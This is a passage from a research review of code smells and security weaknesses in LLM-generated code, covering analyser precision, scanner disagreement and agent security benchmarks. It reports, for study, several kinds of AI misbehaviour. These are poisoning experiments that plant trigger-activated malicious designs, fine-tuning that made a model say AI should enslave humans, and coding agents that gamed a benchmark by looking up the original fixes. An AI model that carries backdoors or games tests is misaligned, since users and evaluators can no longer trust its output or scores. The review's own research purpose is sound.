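*A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) added a version of the score that rescales each token's probability, from 0 for the lowest at that position in a reference sample to 1 for the highest. This reduces the advantage of tokens that are always easy to predict.

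The study then estimated how four factors affect the score: how the model picks its next token, the model's size, its architecture (the design of its network) and the type of prompt. It adjusted for features such as code length and the number of syntax errors. The type of prompt and the architecture mattered most, and changing the prompt could make the model less likely to produce smells. This fits the 2021 tests of Copilot, in which a single insecure function elsewhere in the file made nearly all the suggestions insecure.

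The study doesn't test whether smells pass from training data to output, because training data was not one of the four factors. It does show that training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same model becomes more or less likely to produce a smell depending on the prompt. The effect of architecture is harder to interpret because models with different architectures usually come from different companies and have different training data. Differences in their output may come partly from the data.

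### How much of the evidence is controlled

He et al. looked for links between problems in training data and problems in generated code across the 114 papers in their 2026 review. They found such links in 67 papers and sorted them into 12 families, five of which relate most directly to smells. The last column gives the most informative design the review describes for each.

| Problem in the data and in the output | Papers | Most informative design |
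|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or outdated code | 14 | Training with and without code that fails to compile |
| Vulnerable code | 10 | Deliberately adding malicious examples |
| Missing input checks or error handling | 2 | Removing several kinds of poor data at once |
| Unclear names or comments | 2 | Fine-tuning on simplified code, with 50 outputs rated by people |
| Poor structure | 1 | No experiment; the link is the researchers' interpretation |

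The number of papers on a link is weak evidence of how strong it is. The ten papers on vulnerable code include Jahanshahi and Mockus's search of The Stack v2, which found vulnerable files in the dataset but did not test any model. They also include Asare and colleagues' study of Copilot, which tested a model without access to its training data. Neither compared a model's training data with its output. He and colleagues don't count how many of the 67 papers ran controlled experiments, but they say few studies change one property of the data while keeping the model and the way it generates code the same.

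The review also understates the evidence on maintainability. It cites Improta and colleagues' experiment for the small fall in syntax errors, from 7.13% to 6.68%, but not for the much larger fall in flagged functions. Most of the flags that disappeared concerned maintainability, so at least one controlled result exists for this category, although the review lists none.

Experiments with poisoned data show most clearly that a model can learn insecure code from examples. In one that the review describes, researchers added malicious chip designs to the training data, each paired with a particular trigger in the prompt. The trained model then produced the malicious design when a prompt contained the trigger. In another, which Improta and colleagues describe, Cotroneo and colleagues put different amounts of vulnerable code into fine-tuning sets of fewer than 700 functions. The more vulnerable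 examples a set contained, the more vulnerabilities the model produced. Because the researchers chose the examples, these results don't measure how much a model learns from the smells scattered through ordinary code.

Some attempts to improve training code have not worked. DataRecipe, a method the review covers, combines several corrections, including restructuring the code and making it match its description better. Models improved with all the corrections together, but restructuring alone and better matching alone had mixed effects, with no significant improvement overall. In Fujii and colleagues' work on rewritten training data, automatic renaming lowered scores on one benchmark by about ten percentage points. The benchmark's tests call functions by name, so a correct program can fail if its function has a tidier name than the one the tests use. Xue and colleagues' gains may therefore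 not carry over to other rewriting methods or other tests.

All the models in the two cleaning experiments are small by current standards, with at most 16 billion parameters, and the cleaned code was the last data they were trained on. Commercial models usually get further training after public code, which could weaken patterns learned from that code or add new ones. Nobody outside the companies that build Copilot can measure how smells in its training data affect its output, because that would require training the same model twice on different versions of the data.

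### Fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code

Insecure training code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying that it is insecure. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o did not.

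Two controls in Betley and colleagues' experiment make it unlikely that ordinary smells cause emergent misalignment. The model did not become misaligned when it was trained on secure code, or when it was trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The difference must therefore come from the context, in which the assistant was either harming an unsuspecting user or doing what the user wanted. Code isn't necessary for the effect, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced similar changes with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A forgotten time limit or an outdated hash function in a public repository rarely looks like an attempt to harm anyone. Such lines are also a small part of a training corpus, whereas Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning set consisted entirely of insecure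 examples.

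## How often a flag is correct

Every smell count includes some false flags and misses some real smells. Researchers usually estimate the false flags by inspecting a sample by hand. In the studies that did this, between 28% and 100% of the flags were correct. Much of this range comes from differences in who inspected the flags and what they accepted as correct, not from the quality of the tools. Missed smells are harder to estimate because an analyser's output doesn't show where they are.

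### Checks by the researchers who ran the tools

Siddiq and colleagues inspected 384 Pylint flags and 380 Bandit flags from their scans of training data and generated code. They judged all the Pylint flags and 345 of the Bandit flags (90.8%) correct. In the study by Improta and colleagues, two authors checked 400 Semgrep flags, and a third decided the nine on which they disagreed. They judged 391 of the flags correct (97.75%).

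These samples are large enough to show that most flags in the whole collection would pass the researchers' test, but they are much weaker evidence about any one part of it. Siddiq and colleagues drew nearly all of their sample from the training datasets, which had nearly all of the flags, and checked only one Pylint flag and one Bandit flag from Copilot's suggestions. Even if half the flags on Copilot's code were false, a single check would have a 50% chance of finding a correct one. Bandit raised only seven flags on Copilot's suggestions, so the researchers could have checked them all.

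The Bandit sample also underrepresents Code Clippy, the dataset of whole files from GitHub. Code Clippy has 81% of Bandit's flags in the three training datasets but only 49% of the flags that the researchers checked. If Bandit was wrong more often there than in the other two datasets, its precision over all flags would be below 90.8%.

Semgrep's precision for security issues could be lower than its overall 97.75%. About a fifth of the functions that Semgrep flagged in The Stack had a security issue, so a random sample of 400 flags would include perhaps 80 for security. If all nine false flags were among those 80, the precision for security would be about 89%.

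### What "correct" can mean

A flag can be correct by one test and wrong by another. The loosest test is whether the code matches the rule as written. A stricter test is whether the code has the smell the rule is meant to find, and the strictest is whether an attacker could exploit it.

The table applies all three to lines that SLIC, Rahman and colleagues' linter for Puppet scripts, would flag. The first two lines come from *Leveraging Practitioners' Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2022), and the other two are invented.

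| Flagged line | Matches the rule | Has the smell | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `md5checksum = '07bd…'` | Yes | No | No |
| `cron_user = 'root'` | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| `$db_password = 'v7-harbour-lamp'`, in a throwaway test | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same password, on a public server | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SLIC flags the first line because it contains "md5", the name of an outdated algorithm, but the line only stores a checksum for comparing files. The second line names the account that runs scheduled jobs, and the 2019 catalogue lists user names as secrets. SLIC's precision on these four flags is 100%, 75% or 25%, depending on the test of correctness.

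Pylint's perfect score probably reflects the loosest test. If a line has 101 characters and the limit is 100, there is nothing to dispute.

For Bandit, Siddiq and colleagues say they considered whether somebody could exploit the smell. They must have applied this test generously. If the checked flags had the same mix of rules as the datasets they came from, about 237 of the 380 were for `assert` statements. They rejected only 35 flags, so they would have accepted roughly 200 or more of the `assert` flags, although these statements usually protect nothing that an attacker would want.

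The annotators in Li and colleagues' study of Copilot and four competitors were stricter. According to Paul and colleagues, both annotators confirmed 62.7% of a sample of flags from SonarQube and CppCheck, and 11.0% were false positives. The two annotators agreed 91% of the time, so disagreement can't account for all of the remaining 26.3%, and they presumably had a middle option such as "unsure". Precision was between about 63% and 89%, depending on how the remaining flags are counted.

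This result is more relevant to Copilot than the other hand-checks, because the flagged code was written by AI tools. Agreement was high for this kind of work, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Rahman and the second reader reached only 0.5 and 0.6 when they drew up their catalogues. Paul and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as evidence that people agree poorly about smells.

### What script owners thought of SLIC's flags

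Reis and colleagues tested SLIC on new scripts and found a precision of 28%. The original study had reported 99%, based on 58 flags.

Reis and colleagues first ran SLIC on scripts from 1,419 repositories, which produced 31,990 flags. Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, judged 502 of these. Half of the sample included flags from each rule in proportion to how often it fired, and the other half had 36 flags for each of the seven rules. The students initially agreed on 482 flags.

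The researchers then asked maintainers of such scripts about the flags. They scanned 287 projects that were active in 2020 and posted 228 reports to projects whose maintainers belonged to an online Puppet community. Maintainers answered 51 of the reports, and 33 answers were clear enough to use. Those 33 answers covered 298 flags, of which the maintainers accepted 83.

| Who judged SLIC's flags | Flags | Precision |
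|---|---|---|
| The original study | 58 | 99% |
| Two doctoral students, flags in proportion to frequency | 250 | 64% |
| The same students, equal numbers per rule | 252 | 55% |
| Owners of the scripts | 298 | 28% |

Part of the drop from 99% comes from using a larger and more varied set of scripts. SLIC's rules match names and text, so they do best on scripts similar to the ones studied to write them. The students, who had no part in designing SLIC, rejected more than a third of its flags.

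The reports sent to owners had titles such as "Potential vulnerability in Puppet file", so the owners judged whether a flag was a vulnerability, while the original study looked for smells. One owner agreed that some "todo" comments shouldn't be there but said they only marked operating systems to add later. Others objected to flags on user names. The names of default accounts are in Puppet's public documentation, and Reis and colleagues note that the CWE list doesn't treat a user name without a password as a threat. User names made up 48% of the hard-coded secrets that SLIC detected.

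The owners accepted one of the 73 flags for unencrypted web addresses, the lowest rate for any rule. They accepted 36% of the flags from all other rules combined. For hard-coded secrets, they accepted 39%, which is the most important figure because that rule produces about 70% of SLIC's output.

The 28% is less certain than a sample of 298 flags would normally make it, because it rests on 33 opinions. Each report covered nine flags on average, and a single reply such as "All false positives" settled all of them. Some owners may also have been reluctant to admit to a vulnerability on a public page.

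### Replies to the original bug reports

Rahman and colleagues got much more agreement when they asked project owners about flags. For a 2019 preprint of their study of Ansible, Chef and Puppet, they reported 1,500 randomly chosen flags to them. Of the 187 replies, 130 (70%) agreed with the report. In their earlier study of Puppet alone, owners agreed in 148 of 212 replies (also 70%). Another version of that study's abstract gives 67 of 104 (64%), presumably because it was written before all the replies came in.

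The 70% covers only the owners who replied. Nobody answered 1,313 of the 1,500 reports (88%). The agreement rate across all the reports would be anywhere from 9% (130 reports), if every silent owner disagreed, to 96% (1,443 reports), if they all agreed.

Even a moderate difference in response rates could distort the result. Suppose owners agreed with only 600 of the 1,500 reports, or 40%. If 22% of the owners who agreed replied, and 6% of those who disagreed, the researchers would receive about the same 130 favourable and 57 unfavourable replies that they did. Owners who find a report useful have a reason to answer it, while those who think it is noise may just close the page. The bias could also favour disagreement if annoyed owners are quicker to reply.

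Reis and colleagues had the same problem, with usable answers to 14% of their reports. They also put all flags of one kind in a project into a single report, so one owner could reject dozens at once. Rahman and colleagues chose individual flags at random, which spread them over more projects. The 70% and 28% figures are therefore compatible, and neither reliably estimates what owners in general think.

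### How the feedback changed the rules

Reis and colleagues wrote a new linter, InfraSecure, using the owners' objections and advice from engineers at the company behind Puppet. It has revised versions of SLIC's seven rules.

| Rule | Example of a false flag | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | A condition that tests whether `$userdata` has an entry | Check only lines that assign plain text |
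| Hard-coded secret | The standard account `www-data` | Skip known default accounts and placeholders |
| HTTP without TLS | The address of Debian's software archive | Skip trusted sites, from a list each team can edit |
| Suspicious comment | A reminder with "todo" or "later" | Remove those keywords |
| Weak cryptography | `md5checksum = '07bd…'` | Skip checksums |
| Unrestricted IP address | A description that mentions 0.0.0.0 | Require the whole value to be an address |

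InfraSecure also has separate rules for user names, passwords and keys, so a team that finds the user-name flags useless can switch them off. Three new rules check for weak passwords, web addresses with look-alike letters from another alphabet, and software versions with known vulnerabilities.

Reis and colleagues first tested two of the changes, flagging only assignments and checking the value more closely, on the 250 flags that the students had judged from a sample proportional to frequency. The new linter dropped 45 of the 91 false flags and 12 of the 159 correct ones, which raised precision from 64% to 76%. Precision doesn't reflect the loss of correct flags, because it is calculated only from the flags that remain. The finished version could also miss real passwords, because its password rule now skips the value "changeme", which is a placeholder in many scripts but a working password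 in others. The new rule for weak passwords may catch it instead.

In the final test, 131 practitioners each judged three flags. Fourteen of the practitioners came from Puppet communities, and the rest were paid participants screened for relevant experience. They judged 255 flags correct and 54 false, a precision of 83%. Another 34 answers were "I'm not sure", and counting those as not correct would lower precision to 74%.

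The paper presents this as an improvement from 28% to 83%, but the two figures come from different flags and different judges. Owners judged their own scripts, while practitioners saw a few lines of someone else's. Under the rule for unencrypted web addresses, owners accepted 1 of 73 flags and practitioners accepted 32 of 35. The list of trusted sites removed some harmless addresses between the two evaluations, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 1% to 91%. People who don't know where a script runs seem much more willing to believe that an address is dangerous.

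The fairest comparison uses the same kind of judge for each version. When practitioners judged the flags, InfraSecure's precision was 76% for the first version, 79% for the second and 83% for the last. Better rules clearly helped, but the gain was 7 percentage points, far less than 55.

When Reis and colleagues sent InfraSecure's flags to busy projects, two owners replied that the problems didn't matter to them because their software wasn't in production. No linter rule could account for this objection, because nothing in the scripts shows whether the software is in production.

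### Two scanners on the same output

Different tools can also disagree about the same code without either one misfiring. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform scripts for 17 tasks on Amazon's cloud, and ran two popular scanners on the results. Of 410 valid scripts from Claude Opus 4, 8.5% passed Checkov and 56.8% passed Trivy. (The paper's list of settings gives the model's version as 4.5.)

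A single flag from the scanner was enough to fail a script. The researchers ignored Trivy's low-severity flags, which made Trivy easier to pass. Checkov also enforces policies that many organisations don't need. With the most detailed prompts, its two most common flags across all models were for storage that didn't send event notifications (583 flags) and storage that wasn't copied to a second region (534). Copying temporary files to a second region would be wasteful, for example, though it is sensible for bank records.

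With those prompts, which listed the scanners' checks by number, Claude wrote 134 valid scripts.

| | Passed Trivy | Failed Trivy |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Checkov | 31 | 0 |
| Failed Checkov | 93 | 10 |

Both scanners checked the same 134 scripts. If Checkov's verdicts were correct, Trivy would have found 10 of 103 faulty scripts, a recall of 10%. If Trivy's verdicts were correct, Checkov would have found all ten faulty scripts, but 93 of the 103 scripts it failed would be false alarms, a precision of 10%. The scanners apply different standards, so someone has to decide which standard suits the system before either percentage can be interpreted.

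The choice of scanner also changes how models compare. With the detailed prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 have similarly low pass rates on Checkov, 1.9% and 1.4%. On Trivy, Gemini's pass rate is 79% and GPT-5.4's is only 16%.

A script that passes one scanner may still fail the other. Vargas and colleagues asked the models to revise their failed scripts using both scanners' reports. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 18% to 61% on Trivy and from 0.5% to 2.8% on Checkov. A researcher who used only Trivy would conclude that feedback solves most of the problem.

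### Weaknesses that the tools miss

Measuring recall requires finding every real instance in a body of code, including those that no tool has flagged. Siddiq, Improta, Reis and their colleagues inspected only flagged code, so their checks can't provide a recall figure. Reis and colleagues' comparison of the two linters comes close, since InfraSecure kept 147 (92%) of the 159 SLIC flags that the students had accepted, but that figure leaves out any instances that both linters missed.

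Analysers are usually checked against answer keys. GLITCH found 73% to 98% of the smells in Saavedra and Ferreira's keys, depending on the language. But the keys cover only the smells that GLITCH has rules for, so missing any other weakness doesn't lower its recall. The scripts also came from public repositories, and an analyser may do better or worse on a model's code.

For generated code, the evidence in these studies is indirect. CodeQL alone would not have assessed 14 of the 54 main scenarios in Pearce and colleagues' test of Copilot. Trivy's 10 out of 103 measures its overlap with Checkov, not its recall, because many of Checkov's flags concern optional policies. The figure shows how few of one scanner's flags a second scanner may report.

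Some weaknesses go undetected because nobody scans the code. Vargas and colleagues scanned only scripts that Terraform accepted as valid, which excluded 100 of Claude's 510 scripts and 402 of the 510 from Magicoder, the smallest model. Many of the rejected scripts were for the more complicated tasks, such as configuring encryption keys and network logs, where security matters most. A programmer could fix the error that made such a script invalid and then use it with any weaknesses intact. This problem was smaller for Copilot's short Python exercises, where Bandit failed to parse only 17 of the 656 suggestions.

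### Correcting a count of flags

With both precision and recall, one can estimate the number of real instances from the number of flags. Multiplying the flags by the precision gives the number of correct flags. Multiplying the real instances by the recall gives the same number, because recall is the share of real instances that the tool flags. Therefore:

true instances = flags × precision ÷ recall

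SLIC's 31,990 flags show how much the result depends on precision. Assume for illustration that SLIC finds 80% of the real instances. The original study's precision and the owners' precision then give:

31,990 × 0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 39,600

31,990 × 0.28 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 11,200

SLIC's count is about a fifth too low by the first estimate and almost three times too high by the second. The next table makes the same comparison for 1,000 flags, using three of the precision figures and three assumed levels of recall.

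| Precision | Recall 100% | Recall 80% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.75% (Semgrep, judged by Improta and colleagues) | 978 | 1,222 | 1,955 |
| 62.7% (generated code, confirmed by both of Li and colleagues' annotators) | 627 | 784 | 1,254 |
| 28% (SLIC, judged by script owners) | 280 | 350 | 560 |

A thousand flags could thus correspond to anywhere from 280 to almost 2,000 real instances. Low precision and low recall can also cancel out. A tool with 50% precision and 50% recall produces the right total, although half of its flags are wrong and it misses half of the problems.

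The formula works only if precision and recall refer to the same code, the same mix of rules and the same test of correctness. The owners' 28%, which measures vulnerabilities, should not be combined with GLITCH's recall, which measures smells. The mix of rules matters because precision varies widely between rules. SLIC raised 3,757 flags for unencrypted addresses. Applying the 28% to them would give about 1,050 correct flags, but the owners' answers for that rule imply only about 50. Correcting each rule separately and adding up the results avoids this error.

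Comparisons between human and generated code should also account for precision. Suppose an analyser raises 100 flags on human code and 150 on a model's code, with equal recall. If its precision is 90% on the human code and 63% on the model's, about 90 of the flags on the human code are correct, compared with about 95 on the model's. The model's code therefore has 50% more flags but only about 5% more correct ones.

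### Why smelly samples need a different correction

The ratio of precision to recall also corrects flags per sample and flags per thousand lines, since both are the number of flags divided by a fixed quantity. It doesn't correct the share of smelly samples, because a sample counts as smelly whether it has one flag or twenty, and so the effect of a false flag depends on what else is in the sample.

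The effect of false flags on the number of smelly functions depends on where the flags are. Suppose an analyser raises 100 flags and half are false. If each flag is in a different function, removing the false ones cuts the count from 100 functions to 50. If the flags are in 50 functions, each with one correct flag and one false one, the count stays at 50. A missed smell adds to the count if it is in an unflagged function, but not if the function already has a correct flag.

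Semgrep's scan of The Stack produced 310,051 flags in 219,723 functions. At a precision of 97.75%, about 7,000 of the flags are false. The share of smelly functions would fall from 4.98% to 4.82% if each false flag was the only flag in its function, and would stay at 4.98% if each was in a function that also had a correct flag. The difference is trivial because precision is so high. At a precision of 62.7%, the share could be anywhere from 2.4% to 4.4%, depending on how the false flags were distributed among functions.

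Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by checking whole samples instead of single flags. They would take some flagged functions and some unflagged ones at random, and record whether each contains at least one real smell. The corrected share is then:

(share flagged × fraction of flagged functions with a real smell) + (share unflagged × fraction of unflagged functions with a real smell)

Suppose reviewers confirmed a smell in 95% of the flagged functions from The Stack and found one in 2% of the unflagged functions. The corrected share of functions with a smell would be 4.98% × 0.95 + 95.02% × 0.02, or about 6.6%. Removing the false flags would lower the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point, but adding the missed smells would raise it by almost two points, because unflagged functions outnumber flagged ones 19 to 1.

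## Whether smells predict harm

A correctly flagged smell may never cause harm. A long function may work for years without anyone needing to change it, and an attacker may never find a hard-coded password. The harm from code smells is extra work or more bugs, and researchers have measured both in human-written projects. The harm from security smells is a successful attack, which is much rarer, so most of the evidence covers only some of the steps between the smell and an attack.

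### Smells and maintenance time

*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) tested whether smells slow programmers down. The study used four Java versions of the same web-based information system, each built by a different company. Six hired developers each carried out the same three tasks on two of the systems, while a plug-in in the code editor recorded the time they spent on each file. The researchers then checked whether developers spent longer on files with more smells, counting 12 types of smell.

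Smelly files averaged twice the length of clean ones, and long files take longer anyway, which may partly explain why some smelly files, especially those with Feature Envy, seemed to take more time. The table shows how much of the variation in time the researchers could explain using different information about each file. Every row also accounts for the developer, the system and whether it was the developer's first or second round.

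| Information about the file | Variation in time explained |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The 12 smells | 36% |
| File size | 38% |
| File size and the 12 smells | 42% |
| File size and number of changes | 58% |
| File size, number of changes and the 12 smells | 58% |

File size alone explained slightly more of the variation in time than all 12 smells together. Once the model included file size and the number of changes, the smells explained nothing more, and none was clearly linked to more time. One smell, a class that inherits features it doesn't use, was linked to less time. Doubling a file's length was associated with about 50% more time.

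Adjusting for the number of changes may hide some of the harm, though. If a confusing class makes a developer try three times before the code works, the extra changes are part of that harm. With an adjustment for size alone, Feature Envy was still barely linked to more time. Twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

The study was also small. One of the smells occurred only four times in all the systems, so the study could have missed even a large effect from it. Measuring each file separately is also a problem for Shotgun Surgery, which by definition causes work in other files.

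According to *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), Soh and colleagues interpreted the same data differently. They split the recorded time into reading, searching, editing and navigating, and found that smells mattered more than file size for editing and navigating. The paper also cites an earlier finding by its own team that programmers took 124% longer on average to resolve issues in low-quality code. That is a big difference, but the hardest parts of a program may also have the worst code, and issues there would take longer to resolve even if the code were good.

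### Smells, later changes and bugs

*Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) summarises a study by Palomba and colleagues (2018) of 395 versions of 30 Java programs. Palomba and colleagues removed false flags by hand, leaving 17,350 smells they judged real. Between releases, programmers changed the median smelly class 32 times and the median clean class 12 times. Smelly classes also had more bug fixes, with a median of 9 compared with 3.

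The researchers then compared periods when a class had a smell with periods when it did not. Programmers changed most classes less often when the smell was absent, but the number of bug fixes usually stayed about the same. Feature Envy was the main exception. So a smelly class is a good place to look for bugs, but removing the smell may not prevent any. The most likely reason is that smells and bugs both accumulate in the parts of a program that handle difficult tasks.

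Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi looked at SonarQube's rules, most of which cover more minor problems than the smells in that study. They scanned 33 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation at six-month intervals and compared about 102,000 flagged classes with 98,000 that had no flags. To account for size, they divided each class's changes and bug fixes by its number of lines.

The differences were tiny. Their measure, Cliff's delta, compares a flagged class and a clean class picked at random:

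delta = P(clean class has more) − P(flagged class has more)

For changes it was −0.06, meaning the flagged class was six percentage points more likely to have the higher rate. For bug fixes it was −0.005, or half a point. Lenarduzzi and colleagues conclude that flagged and clean classes do not differ in how prone they are to faults.

That conclusion is too strong, because most classes had no bug fixes and nearly every comparison was a tie. Suppose 1% of clean classes and 2% of flagged classes have one bug each. Flagged classes are then twice as likely to have a bug, but delta is only −0.01, well within the range the study calls negligible. The result shows that a flag is little help in predicting whether a particular class has a bug, but it doesn't rule out a substantial relative increase in a small risk.

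A second study, *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?* (Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues, 2019), examined SonarQube's claim that violations of its "bug" rules soon lead to bugs. Four companies had asked for the study because their developers doubted this claim. The researchers traced each bug fix in 21 Apache projects back to the commit that had last changed the fixed lines, and treated that commit as the cause of the bug.

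| Commits | Number | Caused a bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a "bug" rule | 374 | 32 | 8.6% |
| Broke no "bug" rule | 39,144 | 1,124 | 2.9% |

More than 91% of the commits that broke a "bug" rule caused no known bug, and the rules missed 97% of the commits that caused one. These results support the developers' doubts about the claim. Still, a commit that broke one of these rules was three times as likely to cause a bug as one that did not. Commit length may explain some of this difference, since longer commits have more chances both to break a rule and to contain a mistake.

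Prediction worked better when a machine-learning model used all 202 rules together. Given one commit that caused a bug and one that did not, it rated the first as riskier 83% of the time. No single rule contributed much, and most of the useful ones were code smells, not "bug" rules. The model had no separate measure of commit length, so it may partly have learned that big commits are risky. But in some cases the researchers could see how the smell led to the bug. For example, a programmer commits an empty method with a "TODO" note, forgets about it, and later calls it without realising it does nothing.

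Only a minority of code smells seem to affect quality. *Follow Your Nose* (Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson, 2021) tested 151 Checkstyle rules on 31,687 Java files to find smells that behaved like causes of poor quality. Fewer than 20% did, and only a handful did so robustly. The strongest concerned simplicity, abstraction and defensive programming (guarding against unexpected input). Files without the potentially causal smells were 50% more likely to be of high quality. A total that weights all 151 rules equally would therefore consist largely of flags with no demonstrated effect. In the Java exercises, Checkstyle's indentation rule alone accounted for most of the gap between models and people.

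### What developers prefer

Developers may dislike smelly code even if it causes few bugs. Xue and colleagues showed code written by language models to ten developers, each with more than five years of experience. For each of seven smells, the developers saw a snippet with the smell and one without it, and chose to accept, reject or rewrite each snippet. They marked 76.7% of the smelly snippets for rewriting and accepted 83.3% of the clean ones.

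However, before each pair they read a description and an example of the smell, which showed them what to look for and suggested that it was a fault. The result shows that experienced developers prefer clean code once somebody has pointed out the difference, but not that they would notice the smell themselves or that the smelly code would cause them problems later. The percentages are also slightly puzzling, because ten developers and seven smells should give 70 answers for each kind of snippet, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 70.

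Preference still has practical consequences, because a developer who rewrites three quarters of the smelly suggestions spends time doing so, whether or not it prevents a bug.

### Following a weakness to where it is used

For security smells, one step towards measuring harm is to check whether the program uses the flagged value at all. This invented Puppet script contains two passwords:

```
$db_password  = 'v7-harbour-lamp'
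$old_password = 'tin-lantern'

mysql::db { 'orders':
  password => $db_password,
}
```

The last three lines are a resource, Puppet's term for a block that manages part of a system, such as the database here. SLIC's rule for hard-coded secrets matches both assignments, but only the first password protects anything in this script.

Rahman and Parnin (2022), in *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management*, built a tool called TaintPup to tell such cases apart. It works in three steps:

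1. It reads the script with Puppet's own parser, which avoids some of SLIC's errors. SLIC treats `undef`, Puppet's word for "no value", as if it were a password.
2. It applies SLIC's rules for six of the seven smells, leaving out suspicious comments.
3. It follows each flagged value through the script and reports it only if a resource uses it.

To measure precision, a software engineer spent 745 hours labelling 17,629 scripts and found 4,906 weaknesses. These reached 4,457 resources, or 4.1% of all resources in the scripts, and a single weakness reached as many as 35 resources.

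The researchers report that TaintPup's precision is 2.4 times SLIC's, based on averages of about 89% for TaintPup and 37% for SLIC. They calculated precision separately for each smell in each of five collections of scripts, then averaged the results. This gives weak cryptography, with seven cases, as much weight as hard-coded secrets, with 3,668. The next table instead combines the collections and weights each smell by its number of flags, using the published counts and precision figures.

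| Smell | Confirmed weaknesses | Precision, SLIC | Precision, TaintPup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | 3,668 | 58% | 95% |
| HTTP without TLS | 1,042 | 54% | 96% |
| The other four | 196 | 14% | 89% |
| All six | 4,906 | 51% | 95% |

By this calculation, TaintPup's precision is about 1.9 times SLIC's. It removes nearly half of the flags, which is still a large improvement.

Part of the improvement comes from the definition of a correct flag. The engineer counted a weakness only if a resource used it, which TaintPup checks and SLIC does not. All 4,906 weaknesses reach a resource by definition, so the study can't show what share of hard-coded passwords go unused. It also doesn't separate the flags TaintPup dropped because nothing used the value from those SLIC raised by misreading the code.

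A smell that reaches a resource may still not cause harm. Two of the examples are an empty password for a MySQL database, which could be disastrous, and the user name "Icinga" in the settings for sending messages to Slack. Each counts as one weakness. Conversely, an unused password can be dangerous if it is in a public repository and its owner uses it elsewhere, so TaintPup could drop a flag that matters.

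Rahman and Parnin also asked 24 practitioners how serious such weaknesses are in different kinds of resource. For data storage, 92% chose "severe" or "highly severe", compared with 12% for the systems that automatically build and test software. The researchers think 12% is too low, citing the breach of Codecov, a code-testing company, which affected 29,000 customers. In their largest collection, 69% of the hard-coded secrets were in resources for building and testing.

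### Attacking the finished program

Researchers can also run a program and attack it, without relying on smell flags. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server-side code of web applications in 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios. It first tests whether each application works, then attacks it. In the published results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program in 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

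A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, while an analyser's flag does not. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because an attack outside the benchmark might still work. A benchmark of this kind therefore mainly risks reporting too few flaws, while an analyser can report too many or too few.

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports newer models' results on SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests agents' code on realistic projects. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, SusVibes has 200 tasks covering 77 vulnerability classes. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a solution counts as secure only if it also works.

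| Agent and model, 2026 | Works | Secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (April) | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 (February) | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |

Cursor with GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Codex with the same model, but a smaller share of its working solutions was secure. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark 2026* (Francis, 2026) later covered 24 combinations of agent and model. The best security score had risen to 29.0%, and the median was 14.8%. Some agents had searched the projects' histories for the original repairs, so Endor Labs added a check to detect this and correct the scores.

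Scores from an analyser look much better. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 68%, the highest of the 11 new models it tested on 80 tasks. According to the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes one function and Veracode's own static analyser scans the result.

Veracode's tasks are single functions, while SusVibes tasks involve changes to whole projects, and a solution that doesn't work can still pass a scan. The results therefore don't show that the analyser missed most of the flaws. Endor Labs and Veracode also both sell security products, so neither is a disinterested judge of how insecure AI-written code is. A fair comparison would run the analyser and the attacks on the same programs.

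Code analysis and attack tests can disagree about the same program. Pearce and colleagues counted one C program as insecure even though its random numbers always fit the space set aside for them, so an attack on it would fail. Conversely, if an online shop lets customers open each other's invoices, an attacker finds the flaw in seconds by changing the number in the web address, but an analyser may report nothing.

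### From vulnerability to attack

Attackers exploit only a small share of even the confirmed vulnerabilities in public registers. If that share were 1%, attackers would have exploited about 1,000 of the flaws in a register of 100,000.

The share of smells that lead to an attack is probably far lower even than the share for registered vulnerabilities. Somebody has found each registered vulnerability in a real product and judged it exploitable, and most flagged smells would fail those tests. However, any count of exploited flaws can include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a flaw in a company's private code normally gets no entry in the register, even if an attacker uses it.

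### The chain from smell to harm

A flagged line becomes an exploitable flaw in a running system only if several things are all true. The flag must be correct, the code must run in the actual program, an attacker must be able to influence it, somebody must deploy the program, and reviewers must miss the problem. The probability is a product:

P(exploitable) = P(correct) × P(reachable | correct) × P(attacker control | correct and reachable) × P(deployed | all of these) × P(missed in review | all of these)

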